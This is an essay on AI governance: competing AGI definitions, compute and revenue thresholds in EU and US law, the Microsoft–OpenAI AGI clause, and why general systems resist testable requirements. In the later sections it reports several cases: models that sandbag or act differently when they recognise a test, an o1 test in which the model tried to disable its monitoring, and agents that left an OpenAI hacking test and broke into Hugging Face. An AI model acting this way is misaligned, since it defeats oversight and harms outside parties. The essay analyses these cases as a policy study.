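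Two pioneers of the field set a higher standard. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less reading than a person does, and shouldn't need the whole internet. That would exclude every language model, however well it performed. Ben Goertzel, who has been working with Astra, says it does only things he could do himself, though faster, and lacks a creative spark. A system that did whatever he asked as well as he could, and faster, would meet quite a few definitions of AGI, so his objection rests mainly on its lack of creativity.

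The table gives a verdict on Astra under each of the main definitions and tests, as the evidence stood in early October 2026.

| Definition or test | What it requires | Does Astra qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | An open-ended range of tasks, at any useful level | Yes, as did the models of 2023 |
| Chen and colleagues | Breadth, with expert performance in several fields | Yes, as did earlier models |
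| "Competent AGI" in "Levels of AGI" | As good as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks | Disputed. Forrester says barely, but no test covers most tasks |
| OpenAI's charter | High autonomy, and better than people at most paid work | Not shown |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks in all ten domains | Very unlikely, since what it learns lasts only for a session |
| Hassabis | Every human cognitive function, including continual learning | No, for the same reason |
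| ARC Prize | Acquiring any human skill as efficiently as people do | Not shown, though it does so in the games |
| Metaculus, weakly general | Four tests that a typical graduate could pass | Undecided, as nobody has demonstrated all four |
| Metaculus, first general system | Four harder tests, one with a robot | No demonstration |
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten difficult tasks | Not shown |
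| Forecasting Research Institute | Top professional standard in every non-physical occupation | No |
| High-level machine intelligence | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | No |
| Outcome definitions | For example, 10% growth in world GDP | No |

Several of these verdicts reflect a lack of testing, and some of the missing tests would be easy to run. Hendrycks and colleagues could score Astra on their ten domains with the questions they already have. Testing Astra with a few judges and an old Atari game would nearly settle the weaker Metaculus question. The charter's definition is much harder to check, because someone would have to decide what counts as most of the world's paid work and then watch Astra do a fair sample of it without help.

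## How laws and contracts decide which systems count

Someone who wonders whether Astra is an AGI can leave the question open until somebody runs the missing tests. A developer that may be fined needs an answer now, and so does the official who has to decide whose records to inspect. A coverage rule therefore has to meet some practical demands that a definition of AGI can ignore:

- **Clarity:** developers can tell in advance whether the rule applies to them.
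- **Match:** the rule covers the systems that carry the risk and leaves out those that don't.
- **Resistance to gaming:** a developer can't escape the rule by making a change that leaves the risk as it was.
- **Cost:** checking is cheap, including for firms that turn out to be exempt.

These demands conflict. An official can cheaply check how much computation went into a system, but that is only indirect evidence of what the system can do. A month of testing gives better evidence, but it costs more and the results come later.

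### How the EU turned generality into a number

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, starts from a behavioural definition of a general-purpose AI model. Such a model displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be part of many different products. The definition doesn't require the model to understand anything or resemble a brain. It also doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range or how well the model must perform them, so even a careful developer may not be able to tell whether the Act covers its model.

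The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) admit this problem. They also admit that nobody can draw up a precise list of the tasks such a model must perform, which is the difficulty that led Morris and colleagues to propose a benchmark that testers keep extending. The Commission wanted conditions that many different firms could check easily, so it replaced the open question with a procedure:

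1. The developer estimates the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training the model. It must exceed 10<sup>23</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP).
2. The developer looks at the model's output. The model must generate language, as text or speech, or else generate images or video from text.
3. A model that passes both steps normally counts as general-purpose. In exceptional cases, a model that passes is exempt because it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model that fails counts because it can do a wide range.

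For many language models, a developer can do the first step with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values), and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The formula combines model size with the amount of data, and models with more of both tend to be more broadly capable. The second step favours language because, in the Commission's view, a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which gives it a wider range of abilities than any other kind of output.

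The European Commission did the calculation for several unnamed models. One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and puts it below the threshold. Another has 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and puts it above. Extra training can make up for small size, but nobody would expect the first model to be clearly narrow and the second clearly general.

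The draft guidelines set the threshold at 10<sup>22</sup>, according to *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields. The Commission raised it after deciding that the smaller models among its examples, which academics and non-profits had trained for research, were not typical of what the Act should cover.

The third step returns to the question of behaviour. Suppose a developer uses 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train a model that transcribes speech. The model produces text, so it passes the first two steps, but the Commission would exempt it because it can only transcribe. A song generator is exempt for the same reason. A chess program fails the second step, however much compute went into it, and would also fail the third because it is narrow.

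This approach is sensible because the number easily settles ordinary cases, and lawyers need to argue about "a wide range of distinct tasks" only in unusual ones. But a developer can't rely on the number completely, because the guidelines aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

The Act also sets a far lower standard of generality than any common definition of AGI. A model just above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP may be broad, but nobody would expect it to match a skilled adult at most tasks. It would be "Emerging" at best on the scale of Morris and colleagues. Lawmakers can cover so many models because most duties at this level concern documentation and copyright.

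The company with the invoice agent is very unlikely to count as the provider of a general-purpose model, even if it retrains the model on its own records. Under the guidelines, a firm that modifies another firm's model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose the supplier trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The company would become a provider only if its retraining used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Training the model on a billion tokens of old invoices would take 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of that threshold.

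### Which models carry systemic risk

The Act imposes heavier duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. The definition is again behavioural, since a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law again uses compute as a stand-in, presuming that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

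Developers must estimate training compute before the main training run begins and notify the Commission within two weeks if they expect to cross the threshold. The main advantage of a compute rule over a test of ability is that it can be applied before a model is trained. MIRI, a research institute that favours strict international limits on AI, argues in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that thresholds would ideally apply directly to capabilities, but nobody knows a model's capabilities until it has been trained, and by then it may be too late to contain a dangerous one.

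A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the leading ones, for example with benchmark scores. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the duties still apply while the European Commission considers the case. The Commission won't accept the argument that a model carries no systemic risk because its developer has added safeguards. That's reasonable, since the model is covered so that somebody assesses and maintains those safeguards.

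The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII of the Act and summarised in *Recital 111* on the Commission's website, include the quality and size of the training data, the number of users, the model's level of autonomy and the tools it has access to. In its published answers about AI agents, the Commission adds that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. These criteria come much closer to what makes the invoice agent risky, which is that it can move money.

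Designation fits the rules more closely to the systems they are meant to cover, but it makes their scope less clear. A developer can calculate in advance whether a model will pass the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold, but it can't calculate how an official will weigh the model's access to tools against its number of users. The law limits the effect of this uncertainty by applying the duties only once the developer has been told of the decision. A developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

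### What a compute count misses

A compute threshold is useful only if compute is a good guide to what a model can do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends compute as an indicator of a model's capabilities and risks. The European Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy" but the most suitable one for now.

One weakness is that some ways of making a model more capable add little to its compute total. In distillation, a developer uses a large "parent" model to train a smaller one, which can gain much of the parent's ability. The compute used to train the parent doesn't count towards the smaller model's total. A developer must count the compute used to generate private artificial training data, including discarded samples, but not the compute used to generate publicly accessible data. A firm could therefore lower its total by publishing its data, though competitors could then use it too.

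These exclusions exist because officials can't easily tell public artificial text from other public text, and because a rule that counted every ancestor of a model would be hard to apply. Estimates also need some tolerance, so the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. A developer could honestly report 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for a model whose true total was 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The Commission can still designate a distilled model that performs like a leading one, so these allowances don't give developers an easy way to escape the rule.

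The count also leaves out the harness. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 36 points when ARC Prize changed the harness, though the model's training compute stayed the same. Removing the invoice agent's instruction to ask about bills above £5,000 makes it much more dangerous and requires no training. Regulators can use a compute rule to identify the suppliers of powerful models, but not to tell whether someone is using a model safely or recklessly.

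A fixed compute threshold also becomes less selective over time. *Training Compute Thresholds* reported in 2024 that the compute used for training was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a typical leading model's compute grows tenfold in about 20 months, so many other models soon cross a threshold that only the leaders crossed in 2023. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by the end of 2028. The journalist Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that observers expected tens of models to exceed it within months.

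Whether a fixed threshold should catch more models each year depends on what the rule is for. If a model with a certain ability was dangerous in 2023, the release of a better model in 2026 doesn't make it safe, so catching more models may be right. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission says this isn't a fixed level. As the most advanced models improve, the definition becomes more demanding while the threshold stays the same, so developers of average models end up having to prove that their models don't meet the definition.

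Under a relative definition, a model could lose its systemic-risk status because rivals had overtaken it, even though it could still do everything that had worried people. Removing the status makes sense if society has adapted in the meantime, for instance by fixing the software flaws the model could find. Otherwise, the older model is as dangerous as before and probably cheaper to run.

Meanwhile, better training methods let developers get the same ability from less compute, so the threshold can miss some capable models while covering too many others. The Act allows the Commission to adjust the threshold and add benchmarks without a new law. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, citing an internal note, reported that a review of the threshold was among the year's priorities but that work on the systemic-risk criteria had dropped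 down the list. Two months later, according to Bertuzzi, the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

The Commission's power to impose fines under these rules began on 2 August 2026. A law passed that summer postponed other parts of the Act, but the National Law Review reports that the law did not change the timetable for general-purpose models.

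### American states add revenue

California's SB 53, the first American state law aimed at the most powerful models, also begins with a loosely behavioural definition. It applies to "foundation models", which are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. It then narrows the group by compute and, for the heavier duties, by the developer's revenue. New York's RAISE Act originally used a test based on training cost, but the governor and legislature later agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

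| Rule | Training compute | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Generates language, or images or video from text |
| EU, systemic risk | Above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | None, though the Commission can also designate models below the line |
| California, frontier developer | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | None |
| California, large frontier developer | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
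| New York, as first passed in 2025 | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | More than $100 million spent on compute |
| New York, as amended in 2026 | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year |

Illinois's SB 315 also combines compute with revenue. A model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would count as a systemic risk in Europe but not as a frontier model in California, although its capabilities would be the same in both places.

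Revenue is a clear and inexpensive test. A company knows last year's revenue, its accountants have already checked the figure, and an official can read it without understanding AI. California also counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large firm can't avoid the law by moving its laboratory into a small subsidiary.

Revenue matches risk less closely. It measures whether a developer can afford to comply, and perhaps how many people use its products, but it is a poor measure of what the model can do. A start-up could spend a billion dollars of investors' money on a very capable model before selling anything. California would still treat the start-up as a frontier developer, but with only some of the duties. Exempting small firms makes sense when a duty is expensive and the danger grows with the number of customers, but much less sense when the danger needs only one copy of the model,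 such as help with making a biological weapon.

New York's first version handled the start-up case better, because developers of large models spend heavily on compute even if they have no customers. It also covered some distilled models if the developer had spent more than $5 million on compute for them, which closed part of the gap left by the EU's counting rules. But the cost of compute depends on prices and discounts, so the law could cover one company and not another that did identical training.

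### A contract that depended on AGI

None of these laws depends on whether a system is an AGI, but for several years a very valuable contract did. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and got commercial rights to its technology, but only until OpenAI achieved AGI. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, followed the clause through the companies' public statements.

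The definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague for a contract, because OpenAI and Microsoft could have argued for years about what counted as "most economically valuable work". Willison cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that a 2023 agreement between the companies used a financial test instead. Under that test, OpenAI would have achieved AGI once it had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total.

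The $100 billion profit test does not work as a definition of AGI, because a company could earn that much from a narrow product and a highly capable system could lose money. It was still a sensible contract term, because it let the investors keep their rights until the technology could earn what OpenAI had promised them. But the test, as reported, referred to the ability to generate the profits, so if OpenAI had declared AGI before earning the money, the companies would have had to agree on a profit forecast.

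In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, so OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's exclusive rights on its own word. The revision gave the companies a procedure for settling whether AGI had been reached, but Microsoft's announcement didn't explain what standard the panel would apply, and neither company could know in advance how the panel would decide.

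The companies had also begun to make less of their agreement depend on whether AGI had been reached. The new terms extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. But Microsoft's exclusivity still lasted only until AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

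In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and process were unchanged, but two months later they amended the deal again. According to OpenAI (2026), Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI will continue to share revenue with Microsoft through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison infers from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same.

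The change came just in time to avoid a dispute. Brockman's claims about AGI in September weren't a formal declaration by OpenAI, but if the company had made one under the old terms, the expert panel would have had to decide whether Astra was AGI. Some respectable definitions include Astra and others exclude it, so the panel could have defended either decision, and Microsoft's exclusive rights would have depended on which one it made.

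Two companies with a great deal of money at stake and strong reasons to find a workable test for AGI thus ended up with dates and a cap. Lawmakers can't simply copy this approach because, while a contract that divides money can use a date instead of an event, a law meant to prevent harm has to respond to what systems can do, whenever they can do it.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, uses training compute to decide which models it covers. Developers would have to submit a model for evaluation if training it took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, whether or not they thought it was a superintelligence. Evaluators would then look for superintelligence, among other things. The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals,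 that can match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains, and that may be able to modify itself in ways that escape human control. Matching people in most domains is closer to what Morris and colleagues call AGI.

### Hassabis's proposal to use benchmarks

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed a rule that would cover AI models based on direct tests of their ability. As the Hindustan Times reports, he wants a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that supervises stockbrokers in the United States. The AI industry would pay for it, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would choose a set of benchmarks and update it regularly. A model that reached certain scores would be "Frontier-class", and its developer would be a "Frontier Lab". The body would encourage these labs to follow practices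 such as vetting key staff and publishing technical details.

The proposal doesn't depend on Hassabis's very demanding definition of AGI. A model could become Frontier-class years before it met that definition, so he and Altman can agree on the rule while disagreeing about whether AGI has arrived.

A rule based on benchmark scores should match risk better than a compute rule, because the scores reflect what the models can do. A distilled model that performed as well as its parent would get the same result, however little compute it took. The rule is less clear, though, because a developer can't be certain of a score before training ends and has to wait for each new edition of the benchmarks. This matters mainly for newcomers, because a company that already has a Frontier-class model is a Frontier Lab and should be following the recommended practices when it trains the next one.

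The most serious problem with using a test score as a threshold is that developers can game it. They usually want high scores, but if a high score brings unwelcome duties, a developer may prefer its model to do badly. It could get a low score without falsifying anything, by choosing how the model is tested. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 ranged from 17.5% to 99.9% depending on the harness and the effort setting, so if the threshold were 50%, those choices would determine whether the rule covered the model.

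The standards body could deal with much of this by running the tests itself, using tasks the developer hasn't seen and the best harness available, and counting the highest result. ARC Prize's twelve runs of Astra at different settings cost about $357,000 altogether, which would be a burden for a university group but a small expense for a company that trains leading models. A model might still perform worse on purpose when it recognises a test, and changing the harness wouldn't fix that.

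Under Hassabis's version, which only encourages good practice, some companies may want the label because customers associate "frontier" with quality. Those companies would have an incentive to exaggerate their systems' capabilities, so the body would need to guard against overstatement as well as understatement. The companies that fund the body would also have a reason to lobby over which benchmarks it uses. Independent board members would help only if they could outvote those from the industry.

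The phrase "certain thresholds on a set of benchmarks" is also ambiguous for models with uneven abilities, because it could apply to the average score, every score, or any one score. Suppose the threshold is 60 and a model scores 95 on a hacking test and 20 on each of four other tests, for an average of 35. The rule would cover this model only if one score above the threshold were enough.

The dispute over how to define AGI is mostly about whether weaknesses should disqualify a system, but strengths matter more for a coverage rule. A model that can break into a power company's computers is dangerous even if it can't remember what happened last week. The body should therefore look at a system's highest scores on abilities that could cause serious harm. If it looked at the highest scores on every benchmark, it would also cover a chess program, whose superhuman ability is harmless.

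Hassabis separately wants rigorous assessments of models in fields such as cybersecurity and biological threats. If the body used general benchmarks to decide which models to assess, it could miss a narrow but dangerous one. If it used dangerous abilities, it would have to test many models to find the few dangerous ones. A low compute threshold could serve as an easy first filter. Developers would submit models above it for a short test, and only those with high scores would face the full assessment. Officials would still need a power like the EU's to designate dangerous models that fall below the threshold.

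### Whether law should drop the category

If laws and contracts can use compute, revenue and test scores to decide which systems count, perhaps policymakers should stop using the term "AGI". In *Stop Treating "AGI" as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the term creates an illusion of consensus, because people seem to share a goal when they have different systems and values in mind. They recommend more specific and more varied goals, chosen by a wider group of people. They were writing about research, but their point is stronger for law, since a court can punish someone for misreading a word.

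The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further in *The AI Con* (2025). They regard even "artificial intelligence" as a marketing term for a mixed collection of technologies, and argue that predictions of all-powerful machines, hopeful or fearful, distract from the harm that automation already does. For example, when a benefits office uses a bad algorithm to reject claims, the claimants lose their money whether or not the algorithm is a step towards AGI. A rule for benefits offices would protect them better than a rule for AGI.

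One can accept that argument without sharing Bender and Hanna's low opinion of the technology. Astra's results make it harder to dismiss general competence as hype, and a capable agent with access to thousands of companies' bank accounts creates risks that no single-industry regulator would see as a whole. But a law can describe those risks without the term "AGI", for example by referring to models above a certain compute threshold or to agents that can make payments.

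*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* also warns that courts in many countries read an undefined term according to its ordinary meaning, which may differ from what experts had in mind. If a statute imposed duties on "AGI" without defining it, a judge might have to choose between Huang's announcement that AGI has arrived and Marcus's complaint that Huang had no evidence. Writing one of the technical definitions into the statute would remove that uncertainty, but officials would then have to run the tests that nobody has yet run on Astra.

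The best reply in favour of the term is that terms have uses besides deciding who must obey a law. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* distinguishes definitions meant for building AI, for studying its effects and for regulating it, and suggests trying to clarify a vague term before giving it up. Governments stockpile masks and rehearse decisions for "a severe pandemic" without agreeing on how many deaths would make it severe, because the possible cases have enough in common. Similarly, a finance ministry could usefully estimate what would happen to tax revenue if AI could do most office work, even if its officials disagreed about what "most" means.

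Congress used the term AGI in its defence authorisation act for 2026, which requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI. The committee's work includes studying systems that might approach or achieve AGI. If it studies a system that turns out not to be AGI, it will have wasted some time, but no company will have broken the law as a result.

Planning with a vague term causes problems if the planners treat AGI as a single event and wait for it. AI systems are improving unevenly, so an agent may be able to run a company's accounts, or break into them, long before anyone agrees that AGI exists. The Pentagon's committee would do better to choose particular abilities and decide how it would respond when a system first showed each one.

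## Why requirements are hard to specify when tasks cannot be listed

A developer whose model passes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP knows that the EU AI Act covers it, but it also needs to know what it must then do. If the model can do more things than anyone can list, a sceptic may doubt that a legislature can say. The sceptic's argument runs as follows:

1. A product requirement states how well a product must perform for its intended purpose, which is the use for which its maker says it is meant.
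2. A broadly competent system has no closed list of purposes.
3. Testers can therefore try only some of its uses.
4. Success in those uses doesn't limit what the system will do in others.
5. So nobody can write a requirement that limits the system's behaviour and that an inspector can also check.

It is easy to write a requirement that limits behaviour or one that can be checked, but harder to write one that does both. "The system must cause no serious harm in any use" limits behaviour, but no inspector could confirm in advance that a system meets it. "The agent must settle 195 of these 200 invoices correctly" is simple to check, but it leaves open what the agent will do with the next invoice.

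### Intended purpose and the health chatbot

Basing requirements on a product's intended purpose works well when the product has one job. Suppose a company sells software that finds broken wrists in X-rays. Testers know to run it on wrist X-rays that doctors have already diagnosed, then count the fractures it misses and the ones it wrongly reports. The maker knows which risks to consider and can leave out unrelated ones, such as bad tax advice. The *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* from the MHRA, Britain's regulator of medicines and medical devices, describes intended purpose as a core principle of device regulation.

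A general chatbot has no such job. Someone may ask it about a mortgage, then a rash, then a recipe. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) reports that two popular language models, when prompted, readily gave the kind of advice on clinical decisions that a regulated device gives, in a range of scenarios. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not authorised any language model for this use.

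Makers of such models can often stay outside medical device law because the law starts from the purpose they state, although the danger comes from how people use the models. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, a systematic review, reports that regulators can exclude an application that its makers didn't design for medical purposes or intend as a replacement for clinical judgment. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* points out that the makers of general models tell people not to use them for clinical decisions, while the public increasingly relies on them for health decisions.

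In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which draws on health records that users upload. *AI in Medicine* (2026), from Harvard's Petrie-Flom health law centre, reports that OpenAI offers it to help users understand test results and prepare for appointments, but not to diagnose conditions or screen symptoms. Team Consulting's *Regulation by design* (2026) quotes the disclaimer, "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". A user who uploads a blood test and asks what it means may not notice when the answer moves from explanation to diagnosis.

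The Petrie-Flom Center article argues that a maker's stated purpose isn't enough to exempt a product from FDA regulation. Clyde & Co's *ChatGPT Health* (2026) notes that nobody used to regard models like ChatGPT as meant for medical use, but that some would now say OpenAI has clearly crossed into it. Pye's *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK* (2026) reports that OpenAI was keeping the product out of the UK and the EU until it had worked through further compliance measures.

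Regulators who disregard the disclaimer can bring the chatbot under device law, but they then have to specify how well it must perform and on what, which is hard because its users can ask about any illness. A maker can avoid this problem by giving a language model a narrower job. In July 2026, McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* reported that the FDA had cleared its first software device that uses a language model to talk to patients, made by the company UpDoc. The law firm expects later clearances to depend on each product's intended functions, safety and efficacy.

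UpDoc's clearance shows that premise 2 applies to some products built on language models and not to others. But a maker can't limit what a model does just by describing its purpose narrowly. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that a general model keeps its general capabilities after a provider has adapted it to one medical task. It argues that this conflicts with EU device law, which requires the provider to define, estimate, reduce and monitor the product's risks. An assistant sold for adjusting blood pressure pills might still answer a question about chest pain, so the maker would have to block such questions and then test the block.

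### What 3,000 successful runs establish

Suppose the invoice agent handles 3,000 test bills without a serious error. If its true chance of a serious error on any one bill is p, and errors on different bills are independent, the chance of getting through all 3,000 without one is:

(1 − p)<sup>3000</sup>

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. At any higher error rate, a clean record would be even less likely, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the agent fails on no more than about one bill in 1,000. Under the "rule of three", a statistical shortcut, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n runs without a failure is roughly 3/n.

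The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't rule out a rate that would produce 1,000 failures in a million bills. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million clean runs for a single job. Even the weaker limit of one in 1,000 would take 1.5 million runs to establish separately for each of 500 jobs.

The calculation also assumes that the test bills resemble the bills the agent will meet at work. Suppose 1% of real bills are of a kind that no tester thought of, and the agent gets half of those wrong. It will make 5,000 serious errors in a million bills, which is five times the limit. Fraudsters increase the number of errors because they look for such bills.

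Testers of ordinary products also work from samples. An engineer doesn't need to test a bridge with every possible combination of lorries, because she knows how steel behaves, and a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold five. Nobody has a comparable rule for language models, because their abilities are so uneven. Premise 3 is true of nearly everything we regulate, but it matters more for these systems because we know less about how they behave in untested cases.

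### When later behaviour differs from the test

A test can miss an ability that the system already has. Suppose testers ask an agent to find security flaws in some payment software, and it finds none. A month later, a user gives the same agent a worked example and a way to run code, and it finds three. The testers had failed to elicit the ability, meaning they hadn't found the prompts and tools that bring it out. A requirement that a model be *unable* to do something dangerous is especially hard to check, because a single success would disprove it, but failures prove only that the model didn't do it under the conditions tested.

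The system can also improve after the test without any retraining, as Astra's did on ARC Prize's games when it got a different harness, so a certificate might be out of date within months. The FDA partly addresses this problem for medical devices by allowing a maker to set out a plan for future changes. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes the permitted updates as bounded and authorised in advance. This approach suits changes that the maker controls, but it is less useful for a general model whose customers write their own harnesses.

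A harder problem arises if the system can recognise a test. In 2015 American regulators found that Volkswagen had put software in its diesel cars that detected an emissions test and turned up the pollution controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model might acquire a similar habit in training without anyone intending it, if good conduct earned rewards mainly in situations that looked like tests. Three million clean runs would then be falsely reassuring, because they would only show how the model behaves when it recognises a test. Testers would need tests that the model can't tell from real work, or records of real work.

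Even when testers measure honestly, their results depend on the test conditions. *The Wicked Nature of AGI* (Doker, 2025) cites a test of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, in which testers told the model to achieve its goal at all costs and it tried to disable its monitoring in 5% of cases. A company can't infer from this figure how often o1 would have done this under ordinary instructions. Nor could it infer from a rate of zero under cautious instructions that o1 would leave its monitoring alone if an employee told it to achieve a goal at all costs.

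In July 2026, an OpenAI test of AI agents' hacking skills led to a real attack. Agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated left the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which investigated, reported in August that hundreds of agents took part and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents had probably carried out the attack until 20 July, a week after it ended.

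This is strong evidence for premise 4, since an exercise meant to show what agents could do inside a boundary gave no assurance that they would stay inside it. But it also counts against the sceptic's conclusion. The agents exceeded their authorised scope, the set of actions and targets that an operator has permitted. "Stay within your authorised scope" is a short rule that applies to every task without listing any, and investigators could easily tell that the agents had broken it once they had the facts. OpenAI's difficulty was in keeping the agents to the rule and noticing quickly when they broke it.

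### How the law governs people

People have no closed list of purposes either, but the law still regulates them. No statute lists everything a doctor may say to a patient. English courts judge a doctor's negligence by the Bolam test, under which she is not negligent if she acted in a way that a responsible body of doctors would accept. A later case, Bolitho, added that those doctors' opinion must have a logical basis.

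This standard of care covers cases nobody foresaw, because the court applies it to the facts afterwards. Clyde & Co thinks a claim over ChatGPT Health's advice would raise the Bolam and Bolitho questions too. The patient might first have to work out what sort of claim to bring, since it's uncertain in the UK whether generative AI counts as a "product".

The law also uses licences to control general competence before anything goes wrong. A doctor who passes the required examinations may treat conditions that the examinations didn't cover. American states allow only licensed people to practise medicine, and McGuireWoods gives this as one reason to expect that clinical AI will keep supporting clinicians rather than make independent decisions about diagnosis or treatment. A legislature doesn't have to list everything a medical chatbot might say if a licensed person must make the decision and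 take responsibility for it.

So premise 1 is true of product law but not of requirements in general. The sceptic can reply that these methods depend on facts about people that don't hold for AI systems.

The most important of these facts is that people can't be copied. If one doctor misreads a certain kind of rash, she harms some of her own patients, but other doctors will mostly get it right. If a million people consult copies of one model, they may all get the same wrong answer in the same week. Courts can judge doctors one case at a time because different doctors' mistakes are largely independent. Copying also has an advantage, since a developer can correct every copy with one update, which no medical school can do for its graduates.

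*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) argues that AI systems are harder to govern than earlier software because they act within milliseconds and can combine almost any tools in almost any order. A bank has time to notice a bookkeeper who forges one payment a week, but an agent could make thousands of payments in a morning, and a court judgment three years later wouldn't bring the money back. Because an agent can act this fast, a standard of care needs support from limits that take effect before harm is done, such as a cap on the agent's total daily payments.

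Fear of losing her savings, career or liberty can deter an accountant from falsifying the books. An agent has none of these to lose, so the law has to put pressure on its developer or the company that uses it. That works if they expect to pay for the damage, but not if the damage exceeds everything they own or if nobody can trace the agent. Licensing examinations are also weaker evidence of a machine's competence, because people who have the tested abilities tend to have related ones, and a model may not.

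Companies are in some ways a closer comparison than doctors. A Victorian company in England had to state its objects, meaning its purposes, and a contract that went beyond them was void. Under the Companies Act 2006, a company's objects are unlimited unless its own articles restrict them. Parliament relies instead on accounts, audits, directors' duties and penalties. This shows that lawmakers can do without a list of purposes if they regulate records, decisions and the people in charge. But companies still act through people whom the law can punish, so the comparison doesn't settle how to govern an agent that works alone.

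### What Rice's theorem rules out

McCann, who works for the software company Mashin, gives the sceptical argument a mathematical form. He relies on a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program does, regardless of how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

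No checker can examine every program and always report correctly whether it would ever make an unauthorised payment. If one existed, we could take any program that has no access to a bank and add a final step that makes such a payment. The new program would make the payment if and only if the original program finishes running, so the checker's result would also show whether the original finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this for every program.

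Many agents can write and run code in ordinary programming languages, which can express any program. McCann concludes that nobody can govern such agents completely by analysing their behaviour, however good the analysis becomes. He says methods such as content filters and training on human preferences can only approximate complete governance.

The theorem is sound, but it rules out only a checker that always gives an answer and is right about every program. Regulators don't need such a checker. They can use one that approves only the programs it can prove harmless and rejects the rest, including some harmless ones. The theorem also applies to payroll and aircraft control software. Aviation authorities still approve flight software because they need evidence only about the particular program in front of them, and engineers can write that program to be easier to check.

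McCann himself accepts that checks may become possible if developers restrict what an agent can do. An agent with a fixed set of tools and a limited number of steps has finitely many courses of action. A computer could in principle examine them all, but in practice there are usually too many. By McCann's formula, five tools with ten settings each, used over twenty steps, give 10<sup>100</sup> possibilities, as many as the hundred-word conversations in Ned Block's table.

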